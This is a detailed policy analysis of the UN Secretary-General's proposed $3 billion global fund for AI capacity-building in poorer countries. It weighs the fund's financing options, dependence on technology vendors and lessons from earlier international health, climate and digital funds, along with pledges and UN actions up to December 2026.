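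Equal shares would also be strange in practice, because $8 million a year is about six cents for each Ethiopian and about $800 for each Tuvaluan. The fund would reach the most people by concentrating on a few large countries, but providing a minimum for every state would mean spreading its money thinly over many small ones. Guterres described the fund as a way to put a floor under the AI divide, which suggests the second approach, but his budget suggests the first.

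### What happens when the money runs out?

Guterres suggested that the fund could be temporary, with clear goals and benchmarks and an exit strategy for when it meets them. He did not say what the benchmarks would be, or what would happen if the fund's time ran out before it met them.

A time limit makes sense because governments find a temporary fund easier to accept than another permanent UN institution, and the technology may look very different in four years. But AI capacity has continuing costs. An AI centre has to pay for staff, electricity and cloud services every month, and Guterres noted in the United Nations paper that people's skills need constant updating, which requires "ongoing investment".

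The exit plan therefore depends on countries finding other funding. Guterres expects a country that reaches tier 1 to have a better chance of development finance. But he also wrote that countries in both tier 0 and tier 1 find it extremely hard to attract private investment, so moving up a tier would not solve that problem. A country whose grant ended at tier 1 would have to rely on its own budget or on development banks. The fund could reduce this risk by asking every applicant how it would pay the running costs in year five, and by making smaller grants to those without a convincing answer.

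Velasco and colleagues propose a more stable arrangement, in which donors would renew their contributions every three to five years and the fund would keep 12 months of planned payments in reserve. This seems better suited to training people and building institutions. A short-term fund makes more sense for one-off purchases, such as a language data set or safety tests.

### Where would the money come from?

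Guterres called ordinary contributions from governments and foundations the "backbone" of the fund. He added several less common sources because aid budgets are under pressure. Governments had also stressed investment from companies and philanthropy in their request, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page reproduces. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* explains that three of the options would help fill the fund: a contribution on technology transactions, donations from the digital-asset industry, and joint financing with development banks. Bonds and debt forgiveness are additional options that could also work without the fund.

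**A levy on technology transactions.** A group of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. Spread over four years, that is $1.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion a year.

Whether this is realistic depends on which transactions count, and Guterres did not define them. If they were the companies' own sales, a group of firms with combined sales of $2 trillion a year would give between $200 million and $1 billion a year, which would fill the fund in 15 years at the bottom rate or three at the top. Velasco and colleagues cite a projection that the whole AI market will be worth $4.8 trillion in 2033. A levy on every sale in that market would raise between $480 million and $2.4 billion that year.

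Transactions could also mean all the payments that pass through a platform. That would be a much larger base, but also a heavier burden for some companies. A 0.05% donation would take a sixth of the revenue of a payment company that keeps 0.3% of the money it handles, although Guterres expected the donation to be "virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders".

The fund's reliance on voluntary contributions is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Guterres compared the idea with the charge on airline tickets that helps to pay for Unitaid, a global health agency, and with the universal service funds that pay for telephone and internet connections in neglected areas. Governments generally impose those charges by law, so paying doesn't put an airline or phone company at a disadvantage to its competitors. A platform that donated to the AI fund would have no such protection. Even the ticket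 charge has raised just over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. The AI fund would need several times that much each year.

**Digital-asset contributions.** Cryptocurrency exchanges and other blockchain services would donate a small amount on each transaction. Guterres gave no rate or estimate of the yield. He thought the idea appropriate partly because many blockchain operations, like AI, use a lot of computing, but that similarity gives an exchange little reason to donate. The income would also rise and fall with the market, so it would be a poor way to pay salaries.

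**Co-financing with development banks.** A bank would lend money for a project alongside a grant from the fund. NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* reports that development banks have paid for broadband, data centres, digital identity systems and regulatory frameworks over the past decade, but asks whether they are set up to finance the use of AI at scale. Countries have to repay loans, so loans suit a data centre with paying customers better than a team of regulators. Guterres says development finance becomes more practical as a country moves up the tiers, so it would contribute least in the countries where the fund is supposed to start.

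**Bonds.** Guterres took this idea from the vaccine bonds that help fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by those promises, and the programme receives the proceeds immediately. The donors' payments later repay the bondholders.

A bond makes money available earlier, but donors still have to provide all of it, plus interest. That is worthwhile for vaccines, since a child vaccinated this year is protected for a long time. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so donors could still be paying in the 2040s for machines that stopped being useful in the early 2030s. Guterres thought AI bonds would particularly suit large infrastructure such as data centres, but they make more sense for the longer-lived parts of a data centre, such as buildings and power connections, or for training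 people.

Under **debt forgiveness**, a creditor country would cancel part of a poorer country's debt if the debtor invested an equivalent amount in AI equipment, skills and institutions. Suppose a government owes $10 million in repayments over ten years, and its creditor cancels the debt on the condition that the government spends $10 million on an AI centre. The government saves nothing overall, although Guterres described such deals as "immediate fiscal relief". Spending the money at home is probably better for its economy, but if it has to build the centre in the first two years, its budget will be tighter in those years than before. The government would save money only if the creditor cancelled more than it asked the government to spend.

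Creditors could tie debt relief to milestones that are easy to check, such as a minimum amount of computing equipment, a number of trained specialists or a finished national strategy. But a government short of money for hospitals could end up buying computers just to qualify.

Guterres also considered using grants to reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies, but he expected this to work only once a country already has minimum AI capacity. The realistic funding sources for tier 0 are therefore grants from governments and foundations, and perhaps the levy if enough large platforms agree to it together.

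### Would gifts from technology companies deepen dependence?

Some contributions would be computing time, training, models or staff time. The Advisory Body wanted the fund itself to collect and distribute these. In the 2025 design, a separate mechanism would match companies' offers with countries' requests, so the steering committee and technical panels, which would oversee the fund's spending, might not examine these contributions.

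In the United Nations paper, Guterres suggested that the companies could offer countries discounted services and gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in return.

McNeil objects that a fund that relies on money, computing and models from the dominant companies could increase the dependence it is meant to reduce. This could happen without bad intent. For example, a health ministry might build its records system with free cloud credits while its engineers learn one company's tools. When the credits run out two years later, the ministry must pay the full price or rebuild the system elsewhere.

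Countries that rely on foreign AI also risk "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit", according to a warning from the Scientific Panel that McNeil quotes. Foreign governments can also restrict access, as the US administration temporarily did with advanced models in 2026. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that its members could come to depend on outside AI systems that companies have trained on those countries' own national data.

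One reply is that refusing the gifts would not make a poor country independent. A speaker from the UN Development Programme told a UN session in 2026 that AI is already entering countries through vendors and government purchasing, faster than their institutions can keep up. McNeil himself points out that a domestically owned data centre may still run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. Velasco and colleagues argue that a country can gain a good deal of control by adapting foreign technology, without building everything itself. On this view, a donation is harmful only if it leaves the country with fewer options than it would otherwise have.

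In-kind help can also come from others. Guterres's examples include a German government agency that trains officials in AI governance, and UK Biobank, which gives 30,000 researchers worldwide access to health data. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, according to The Eastleigh Voice. A country with more donors to choose from can more easily turn down a bad offer, but it can become dependent on a foreign government as well as on a company.

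The existing safeguards are mostly general. The Advisory Body asked for independent oversight of both money and gifts. Under Guterres's design, countries would receive only help that they had requested and that fit their national AI strategies and shared international commitments. These rules would stop a company from sending a country something it had no use for. They would do little for the health ministry with the expiring credits, because it wanted the credits and they suited its strategy.

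Velasco and colleagues propose firmer rules, including a 25% "vendor cap" on compute, apparently a limit on any one supplier's share, and free access to models developed with public money. Anyone using a country's national data would have to contribute something in return or document the local benefits. Together with published contracts, these rules would make it much harder for one company to take over a national programme. The rules are proposals from outside researchers, and Guterres's design includes none of them.

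Even these rules don't address the cost of switching providers. The matching mechanism could require every donor to state in advance what its service will cost after the free period, and to let users move their data and models elsewhere in a standard format. Neither condition would be expensive for a company that meant to help. Without these conditions, the safeguards are too weak for computing credits and proprietary models, but they are probably adequate for training courses and for models that a country can download and keep, since the donor can't easily take those back.

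The fund could also ask companies for cash and let each country choose its own supplier. Companies would probably give less that way, because spare computing time costs them much less than its list price.

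## What do earlier international funds show about this design?

Guterres modelled much of his design on three sources of money for global health: the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the vaccine bonds behind Gavi, and the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid. All three have raised billions of dollars. But a fund created in 2005 to close the digital divide ran out of money in less than four years, and a UN biodiversity fund that depends on voluntary payments by companies is almost empty. These failures are probably the better guide to the parts of the AI fund that rely on companies' goodwill, because the vaccine bonds and the ticket charge depend on legal obligations.

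### Would paying by results work for AI?

The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries, according to the United Nations paper. In each country, a committee of national stakeholders designs the programmes, and independent experts in health, development and finance review the proposals. The fund then bases its payments on whether a programme meets its targets and spends the money properly. For example, a tuberculosis programme with a target of treating 10,000 patients in a year would receive its next instalment if it treated 9,500 and its accounts were in order, but the fund could hold money back if it treated only 3,000.

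The $65 billion is good evidence that donors have trusted the Global Fund for two decades and that it can spend on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence for paying by results, because the same programmes might have treated as many patients with ordinary grants. Testing this would require comparing similar programmes with and without the payment condition, which Guterres did not do in his case study.

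Health programmes also suit this method unusually well. A course of tuberculosis drugs changes little from year to year, the fund can find out what it costs, and a doctor can test whether the patient has recovered. AI capacity has no similarly stable unit, and T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, a policy brief for the G20, describes "ever changing technological goalposts". A target of 100 GPUs may be sensible in a fund's first year but wasteful in its third, when a better chip or a rented service can do the same work for less.

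A figure in Guterres's paper shows how easily measurement can go wrong. He reported that over 87% of the graduates of a German training course for officials had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", and took this as evidence that the course worked. But a single official doesn't implement a national strategy, so the figure probably counts officials whose governments did. Some of those governments may have sent officials because they were already working on a strategy. Without figures for similar governments that sent nobody, it is hard to tell whether the course had any effect.

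National AI strategies seem a poor choice for payment by results, because a country could earn an instalment from the AI fund with a document it was going to write anyway. Guterres thought they would be particularly suitable.

A fixed test would be closer to counting treated patients. The fund could check how often a model makes serious mistakes when it translates 500 medical sentences into Tigrinya, keep the sentences secret, and repeat the test every year. But models also improve without the fund's help. If the error rate halved because an American company released a better model, the fund would reward progress it had not caused. Testing a comparable language that received no grant would help separate the fund's effect from general progress, at little extra cost.

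When Guterres listed the features of the Global Fund that an AI fund could copy, he left out its independent inspector general. The omission is serious because countries have a reason to exaggerate when their own reports determine whether they get paid.

### What would bonds add?

According to the United Nations paper, the vaccine bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years. Investors supplied the money early and donors repaid them later, so the figure measures how quickly the money arrived.

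An invented example shows the price of that speed. Suppose donors promise an AI fund $100 million a year for 15 years, and investors accept 4% interest. Ignoring fees, the promises are worth this much today:

$100 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $1.11 billion

The fund could spend $1.11 billion immediately, and about $390 million of the donors' $1.5 billion would go to investors as interest.

The more useful feature may be the legally binding promise. The Global Fund relies on ordinary pledges, which donors don't always pay in full. In 2022 they pledged a record $15.7 billion, according to Aidspan, which monitors the fund. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) reports that the fund had received $11.9 billion of that in cash by 31 March 2026. This was 86% of what it calls "adjusted pledges", but only about 76% of the amount donors originally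 announced. Some of the rest may still arrive.

An AI centre with salaries to pay would be very vulnerable to a shortfall of that size. Donors could protect it by signing binding multi-year commitments, which would not require issuing bonds.

### Do voluntary charges raise money?

Schemes comparable to the proposed technology levy have raised very different amounts, depending partly on who decides whether to pay:

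| Scheme | Who decides whether to pay | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Unitaid's ticket charge | Governments, which impose it by law | Over $2.5 billion since 2006 |
| Adaptation Fund's share of carbon trading | Nobody, because the deduction is automatic | $222 million |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | Public bodies and companies buying technology | $6.4 million in nearly four years |
| MassiveGood | Individual travellers | Under $300,000 in four years |
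| Cali Fund | Companies | $7,085 in 20 months |

MassiveGood is the nearest thing to a direct test, because it was a voluntary version of the ticket charge. People booking travel could add a small donation for the same kinds of health projects, and Unitaid gave $22 million to develop the scheme. It was forecast to raise $590 million in 2010 alone, according to TravelMole's *MassiveGood under massive attack by media*. Instead, the foundation behind it spent nearly $20 million to raise less than $300,000, or about $67 for every dollar it collected, according to the Financial Times, as summarised in KFF's *Campaign To Elicit Donations For Health Projects From Airline Travelers Winds Down*.

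The comparison is imperfect because a better-run campaign would surely have raised more. The foundation's managing director, Henk Mulder, said the donation technology had worked well, and blamed an unknown brand and poor communication with high-street travel agencies (PhocusWire's *MassiveGood charity project axed travel technology worked but brand failed*). But the campaign would have had to raise thousands of times more to meet the forecast, and passengers have to pay a legal charge whether or not they recognize the brand.

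Legal charges also have limits. Unitaid's charge raised almost $1 billion in its first three years, according to an interview in Carnegie Council's *Micro donations can make a massive difference in global health*. If that figure and the later total of $2.5 billion count the same kind of income, the charge has since raised an average of less than $100 million a year.

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, receives 2% of the proceeds from carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol. *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2025, updated November 2026) lists $222 million from this source and $1.9 billion in pledges from 26 countries and the European Union. An automatic deduction raises little money when the market it applies to is small.

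Individual donors can be generous in an emergency. The World Health Organization's COVID-19 fund, which closed at the end of 2021, received more than $256 million from 676,626 donors, according to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation (2022). They gave to a famous organisation during a pandemic that threatened them personally. The AI divide is developing much more slowly and is less visible, so a public appeal would probably raise far less.

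#### The Cali Fund

The closest recent parallel to the technology levy is the Cali Fund, which governments created at a UN biodiversity conference in late 2024. Drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies profit from genetic data on plants, animals and microbes that they can download for free. The fund asks them to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover towards protecting nature. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year, but that by October 2026 it had received three payments totalling $7,085 and promises of a further $3,571 from two other companies.

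The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) lists one contributor, $1,000 in donations and $7 in interest for 2025. The Cali Fund is the type of trust fund that Guterres proposed for AI, and its legal structure works even with hardly any money in the fund.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Companies also wanted assurances about how the fund would use their money, and feared that a national government might charge them again for the same data. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation objected that the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies discover medicines. According to Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, no country has or is discussing a law that rewards companies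 for contributing.

Some of this might not apply to AI. Guterres suggested a rate of 0.01% to 0.05%, compared with the Cali Fund's 0.1%, although the two rates may apply to different sums. He also wanted the platforms to join as a group, which would reduce the fear of paying alone. But even at the lower rate, each platform would still be better off staying out while the others paid.

Landry thinks it is too early to call the Cali Fund a failure, and governments could still pass laws to support it. But during the October 2026 talks, the conference president proposed a draft decision that kept the rates "indicative" and referred the fund to a working group (Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*). An AI fund that started with voluntary payments meant to become compulsory later could face the same delays.

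#### The Digital Solidarity Fund

Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed the Digital Solidarity Fund at a UN summit on the information society in 2003. According to APC, a network that campaigns on internet access, his original idea was to ask consumers in North America and Europe for small voluntary donations. Governments rejected the fund that year, but all UN member states endorsed it in February 2005, and it opened in Geneva the next month.

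The final mechanism was cleverer than the one proposed for AI. A city, government or company that joined would put a clause in its tenders for computers and related services requiring the winner to pay 1% of the contract's value to the fund. Every bidder faced the same clause, so no supplier lost business by paying. Suppliers could also raise their bids by 1%, so that the buyer in effect made the donation.

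The Global Digital Solidarity Fund closed in January 2009. Kapya and Jaston (2017), in *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*, attribute its collapse mainly to a lack of money. The promoters failed to win over most rich countries, which bought the most technology, and payments were neither systematic nor binding. Geneva and the small Swiss town of Delémont were among the founding members, but the Swiss government had not decided whether to contribute when Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity* appeared. Even if all of the fund's $6.4 million had come from the 1% clause, it would represent only $640 million of contracts over almost four years.

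Every UN member state endorsed the Digital Solidarity Fund, but hardly any paid for it, so a UN vote for an AI fund would be weak evidence that governments would finance it. The tender clause is still worth copying, because governments now buy a great deal of AI. If several large governments agreed to put a 0.5% clause in their AI contracts, companies would have to accept it to sell to them. The governments would probably bear much of the cost through higher prices, so the scheme would still need willing donors.

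### How quickly would the money reach countries?

An international fund can raise money and still be slow to pay it out. The Green Climate Fund, the world's largest climate fund, approved more than $3 billion of financing for the second record year in a row, according to its *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026). But its ratio of disbursements to approvals is 31%, compared with 76% for the Global Environment Facility, an older fund, according to ThePrint, which draws on a review for the G20. For that review, the G20 IHLEG, an independent group of experts, consulted more than 150 people and questioned the managers of four climate and environmental funds.

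A low ratio doesn't always mean that a fund is slow. Large projects take years to build, and a fund that approves more every year will have a lower ratio than one that has stopped growing. But the Green Climate Fund's payments were already very low eight years ago, according to *The Green Climate Fund commits billions, but falls short on disbursements* (Arkin, 2018). An AI fund with the same ratio would have paid out only $930 million of $3 billion approved, a poor result for a fund meant to last two to four years.

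The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *A Synthesis Study on the Green Climate Fund* (2025) looked for the causes in nearly 130 documents, most of them the fund's own. It reports complex procedures that take a lot of staff time, uneven capacity in recipient countries, and frequent delays once projects begin. These are interim findings from a desk study, and the final review is due at the fund's first board meeting of 2027 (GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *Third Performance Review of the Green Climate Fund (TPR)*). Panellists who discussed the review in June 2026 still described problems with access and with accreditation, the checks an organisation must pass before it can handle the fund's money (GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *IEU Learning Talk* (2026)).

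Tier 0 countries would find this especially hard, because they have the fewest people who can write a technical proposal about AI. The Green Climate Fund has a separate programme that pays countries to prepare, and the evaluators found that it had helped countries set priorities and build institutions. But the fund has been slow to introduce a revised version, and countries remain unclear about what has changed. An AI fund could also pay for preparation, if the preparation grant didn't itself require a long application.

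The AI fund could also avoid creating another set of checks. The G20 review described the routes to climate money as "fragmented and time-consuming" because each fund has its own requirements. Four of the funds have since agreed on a plan to harmonise their procedures. A university or ministry that had already passed one fund's financial checks could qualify for the AI fund automatically, so reviewers could concentrate on whether the AI project made sense. The Adaptation Fund pioneered direct payments to institutions in developing countries, which sets a precedent for bypassing UN agencies.

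The makeup of the board involves a similar trade-off. The Green Climate Fund gives developed and developing countries balanced representation, which the evaluators credit with making it more legitimate to both. They also cite an earlier review which found that competing visions and the need for compromise had left the fund's strategies uneven and unfocused. A steering committee dominated by donors might decide faster, but recipient countries would have less reason to trust it. The AI fund would have a much narrower purpose than the Green Climate Fund, so a balanced board would probably have less to argue about.

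Evidence of the Green Climate Fund's effects is still incomplete a decade after it began funding projects, partly because many projects are young and monitoring has gaps.

Guterres's preferred legal form would not solve these problems, but it has some practical advantages. The Cali Fund's administrator takes 1% of each deposit, and organisations that run projects may charge 7% on top of their project costs. On those terms, a $3 billion AI fund would have about $2.78 billion left for projects, assuming only one organisation handled each grant. The administrator also publishes deposits, project budgets, transfers and spending on a website it updates daily. That is much more open than the aggregate financial reports Guterres suggested.

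However, the Advisory Body found that existing UN pooled funds, such as the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, which has a section for digital projects, struggle to raise more money from companies and other alternative sources. Guterres wanted the AI fund to supplement government money with contributions from those same sources.

### What are donors giving now?

The Global Fund reached its target of $14.02 billion in 2019 but missed its next two targets. For its eighth replenishment, which covers 2026 to 2028, it asked for $18 billion. Donors promised $11.34 billion at a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. By early 2026, it had recorded $11.9 billion from 47 donors and expected a final figure of about $12.9 billion, roughly $5 billion short of the target.

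The Global Fund's largest supporters are under pressure. France cut its support and the European Union delayed its pledge, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact* reports that Britain has lowered its aid target from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income until its finances improve. The United States surprised observers by pledging $4.6 billion in the same year that it dismantled much of its foreign aid system (Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*). That was about 41% of the summit's total, so the summit would have raised far less without the US pledge.

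Some countries that have received the fund's help also pledged money to it. Nigeria pledged $15 million, Côte d'Ivoire $2.5 million and Namibia $1 million, according to a list published by the Global Fund (2025). These amounts are small next to Germany's €1 billion, but they show that poorer governments will contribute to a fund they value. An AI fund might ask for similar token payments, since a government that contributes has more reason to care how the rest of the money is spent.

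Private donors accounted for $1.34 billion of the pledges, or about 12%, according to the Global Fund (2025). This money came from foundations and campaigns with long experience of the fund. If private donors gave the same share of a $3 billion AI fund, governments would still have to provide more than $2.6 billion. Technology companies could afford to give much more, but their wealth alone is a weak basis for a budget.

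Climate funds are also struggling to raise money. The Adaptation Fund missed its yearly target of $300 million in 2023, 2024 and 2025. On 12 November 2026, Solomon Islands became the first country to pledge to the Green Climate Fund's next replenishment (Green Climate Fund, 2026), so no large donor had pledged by then.

Some governments may still pay for AI from outside their aid budgets if they see it as an investment in trade or security. But many of the likely donors are cutting their health pledges, even though the Global Fund can show them treated patients. In response to its shortfall, the Global Fund has shifted money towards the poorest countries with the heaviest burden of disease and told middle-income countries to become self-reliant sooner. The AI fund would also start with the poorest countries, for similar reasons, but its proposed $3 billion is nearly a quarter of what the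 Global Fund now expects to raise for three years of work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

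## How much money has the fund attracted, and who else is paying?

By early December 2026, no government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to the global fund for AI. Guterres does not appear to have published the recommendations he promised in July either. A small or confidential offer is possible, but a large donor would have little reason to keep its pledge quiet. Governments, development banks and companies have announced much larger sums for AI outside the fund, including a $60 billion fund for Africa, though it is hard to tell how much of that money exists.

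### From the appeal to December 2026

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*), the top of the range in his 2025 paper. He named no donors and gave no deadline.

He also said that the General Assembly had "encouraged" him to call for a fund, which overstates what governments did. In the Global Digital Compact, they had asked him only for a paper on voluntary financing options. The United Nations tracker has one milestone for that commitment, the submission of the paper, and lists it as completed, although nobody has had to pay anything.

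Guterres spoke about the fund twice in July, first at the Global Dialogue in Geneva and then at an AI conference in Shanghai, where he called on governments to support it, according to Global Issues. Hickok and colleagues list it among the initiatives he "announced" in Geneva, which could suggest that the fund had opened. On 23 November, after a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN's news service still described it as something he "has proposed" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

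The UN Secretary-General leaves office at the end of December. Hickok and colleagues think building on his initiatives will be a key task for his successor. But the successor could drop the fund without breaking a promise to anyone, because no donor or recipient is relying on it yet.

The Advisory Body proposed the fund in 2024, before the Scientific Panel existed, though some commentators credit the Panel with the idea. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* says of the fund only that it "may help". UNIN's summary of the Panel's November 2026 brief mentions national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources, but no fund.

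### What has the General Assembly done?

The Assembly does not appear to have acted on the fund in its autumn 2026 session. It came closer to the subject in December 2025, when governments reviewed progress since the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which led to the failed Digital Solidarity Fund.

Developing countries wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). The European Union and others preferred to keep the Compact's approach, and they mostly got their way.

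In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments recognised a need to "scale up" financing for digital capacity in developing countries and invited ITU to form a task force to look for gaps in digital finance and recommend improvements in 2027. ITU has to do this "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. The passages on finance do not mention an AI fund.

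The task force will also monitor financial commitments for carrying out the review's conclusions. This may be its most useful job if it tracks what donors have paid as well as what they have promised.

In the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Their main concerns included equitable access, control and accountability. But raising AI in a speech doesn't commit a government to funding anything, and much of the autumn's attention went to AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. At the Barbados summit, Guterres mainly asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework to manage AI risks.

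In late November, one of the Assembly's committees approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* does not mention a fund among the draft's contents. The vote still matters for the fund's prospects because the countries that objected include many of the world's largest aid donors, such as the United States, Britain, Japan, Norway and members of the European Union. They objected to the draft and how it came about, and some might still support a fund. But raising money for a UN project on AI will be harder while the likely donors and many of the likely recipients are voting on opposite sides.

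Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured resources to participate properly in the second Global Dialogue. Sending delegates to a meeting costs a tiny fraction of what an AI centre costs, so this is a discouraging sign for the effort to raise $3 billion.

The fund may not need an Assembly vote. Guterres modelled it on the UN's multi-partner trust funds, which UN agencies can usually set up by agreement with donors. A resolution would give the fund more legitimacy, especially among the countries it is meant to help. But two or three willing governments could probably start the fund without one, so the lack of a donor is the bigger obstacle.

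### Is $3 billion a lot of money?

Guterres told the New Delhi summit that $3 billion was less than 1% of the annual revenue of "a single tech company". For that to be true, the company must have revenue of more than $300 billion a year. Few companies are that large, but the claim is correct for some of them:

| Company | Annual revenue | $3 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2024) | $638 billion | 0.5% |
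| Apple (year to September 2024) | $391 billion | 0.8% |
| Alphabet (2024) | $350 billion | 0.9% |
| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | $282 billion | 1.1% |
| Meta (2024) | $165 billion | 1.8% |

The comparison slightly overstates the burden, because the fund would spend its money over two to four years. Spread over four years, $3 billion is $750 million a year, or about 0.1% of Amazon's 2024 revenue. However, Amazon also has to pay its suppliers and warehouse staff from that revenue.

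Planned investment is probably a better comparison, since it shows what companies already choose to spend on building for the future. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. The fund's target is about 1.4% of that, or five days of that spending.

These figures show that the technology industry could easily afford the fund, but not that it has a reason to pay. The United Nations paper presents AI capacity-building as an investment that will create new markets, and Guterres made a similar point in New Delhi. But a pooled fund creates markets for every company. If Microsoft paid to train Malawi's civil servants through the UN, they might then buy Google's services. If Microsoft instead ran the training itself, they would learn on Microsoft's products, and the company would get the credit. A company that sees poor countries as future customers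 therefore has more reason to spend money there itself than to give it to the UN.

Guterres is asking for almost as much for one fund as member states give the Secretariat for a year. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, which has to cover most of the Secretariat's ordinary work, from human rights investigations to translation.

### Who else is paying for AI in poorer countries?

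Reports on AI funding often mix three kinds of figure. An announced sum is what somebody says they intend to raise or provide. A committed sum is one that a particular donor has formally agreed to pay, and a spent sum has reached a project. Almost all the large figures for AI in developing countries are announcements:

| Initiative | Headline figure | What the figure is | Where the money would go |
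|---|---|---|---|
| Global fund for AI | $3 billion | A target, with no known pledges | The least equipped countries in any region |
| Africa AI fund | $60 billion | A summit's decision to create a fund | Africa |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion | A target | Africa |
| European Union's AI programme | €200 billion | Planned public and private investment | Mainly Europe |
| Microsoft in Indonesia and Mexico | $3 billion | Company pledges | Two large middle-income countries |
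| Google in Africa | $37 million | A company pledge | Africa |

Participants in the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in early 2025 to set up the African fund. In his paper that July, Guterres warned that many of the recent announcements were preliminary and that several lacked a clearly identified source of money. He did not say which ones. Still, some scepticism about the African fund's $60 billion seems reasonable, since it is 20 times what he is seeking for the whole world and he has apparently found no donors so far.

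Even 5% of the $60 billion would give African countries $3 billion, as much as the UN wants to raise for all regions combined.

The AI 10 Billion Initiative, from the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), aims to mobilise $10 billion. In development finance, "mobilised" money usually includes loans and private investment that a bank hopes to attract, as well as the bank's own money. A $100 million data centre might count in full even if the bank lent only $20 million of the cost. The $10 billion target is therefore not directly comparable with a $3 billion fund that would mostly give grants.

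Microsoft plans to invest a total of $3 billion in Indonesia and Mexico, the same amount Guterres wants for the poorest countries, but these are commercial investments in large markets and can't substitute for the fund.

Guterres reports that development banks and governments are already paying for some AI capacity-building work, including a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Development, but he gives no total. The UN also runs several programmes, such as ITU's AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners and offers free or low-cost training, and UNESCO's training on AI for the public sector. He thinks these programmes need more money and better coordination to have much effect.

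### The network of capacity-building centres

The UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building has advanced further than the fund. In his 2025 paper, Guterres invited governments to create AI centres and offer them to the network. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had nominated centres, including China, which also has its own new international AI organisation.

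The centres would share their work and help arrange in-kind contributions from universities, companies and governments. For example, a centre in one country might offer a course on testing medical AI, and a health ministry in another could send staff to attend.

A nomination is much easier to obtain than a pledge, which probably explains the difference in progress. A government can nominate an institute it already runs and pays for. It keeps control of the staff, decides what to offer and to whom, and gets some prestige from hosting part of a UN network. A donor to a pooled fund gives up most of that control.

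The same features limit what the network can do without money. Countries that already have experts and equipment are best placed to host a centre, and the least equipped countries will mostly send people to centres elsewhere. Somebody has to pay for their travel, their staff's time and the computers they need when they get home. Otherwise, a health ministry could send its three people on the course and then have nothing to run the tests on. The fund could usefully pay for what host countries don't cover.

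The number of nominations is also a poor measure of activity, because one centre might train 1,000 officials a year while another might hold an annual workshop. Until the network publishes what each centre provides, the figure of "more than 20 countries" measures political interest.

### Would a UN fund fill a gap or duplicate other work?

Guterres's best evidence of a gap is his count of 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa that the recent announcements might not reach. Ten are least developed countries, and the other 38 are landlocked or small island states that are not in that poorest group.

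That makes the count less persuasive than it looks. The UN's list of small island developing states includes Singapore, and its list of landlocked ones includes Kazakhstan, and both can pay for a good deal of AI themselves. Being landlocked or an island hampers a country's trade, but it is only a rough sign that the country lacks AI. The count also measures whether announcements cover a country, and the African fund shows that an announcement does very little for a country until somebody provides the money.

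Most of the world's least developed countries are in Africa. If the fund concentrated on the 48 states that others have missed, it would pass over most of them because of a $60 billion promise that may not be kept. If it ignored the promise and the money did arrive, some African ministries could have two or three donors competing to build them an AI centre while Pacific islands still had none. The sensible solution is to look at what each applicant has actually received, and to check again every year.

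Duplication is already a problem inside the UN. UNDP has both an AI Landscape Assessment and an AI Readiness Assessment, and UNESCO has its own method for measuring a country's readiness for AI. The three may measure somewhat different things, but a ministry with four people working on technology could spend months completing them all. In the December 2025 resolution, governments called on a UN working group to map existing capacity-building programmes and identify gaps (CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*). It would make sense to finish that map before deciding what a new fund should pay for.

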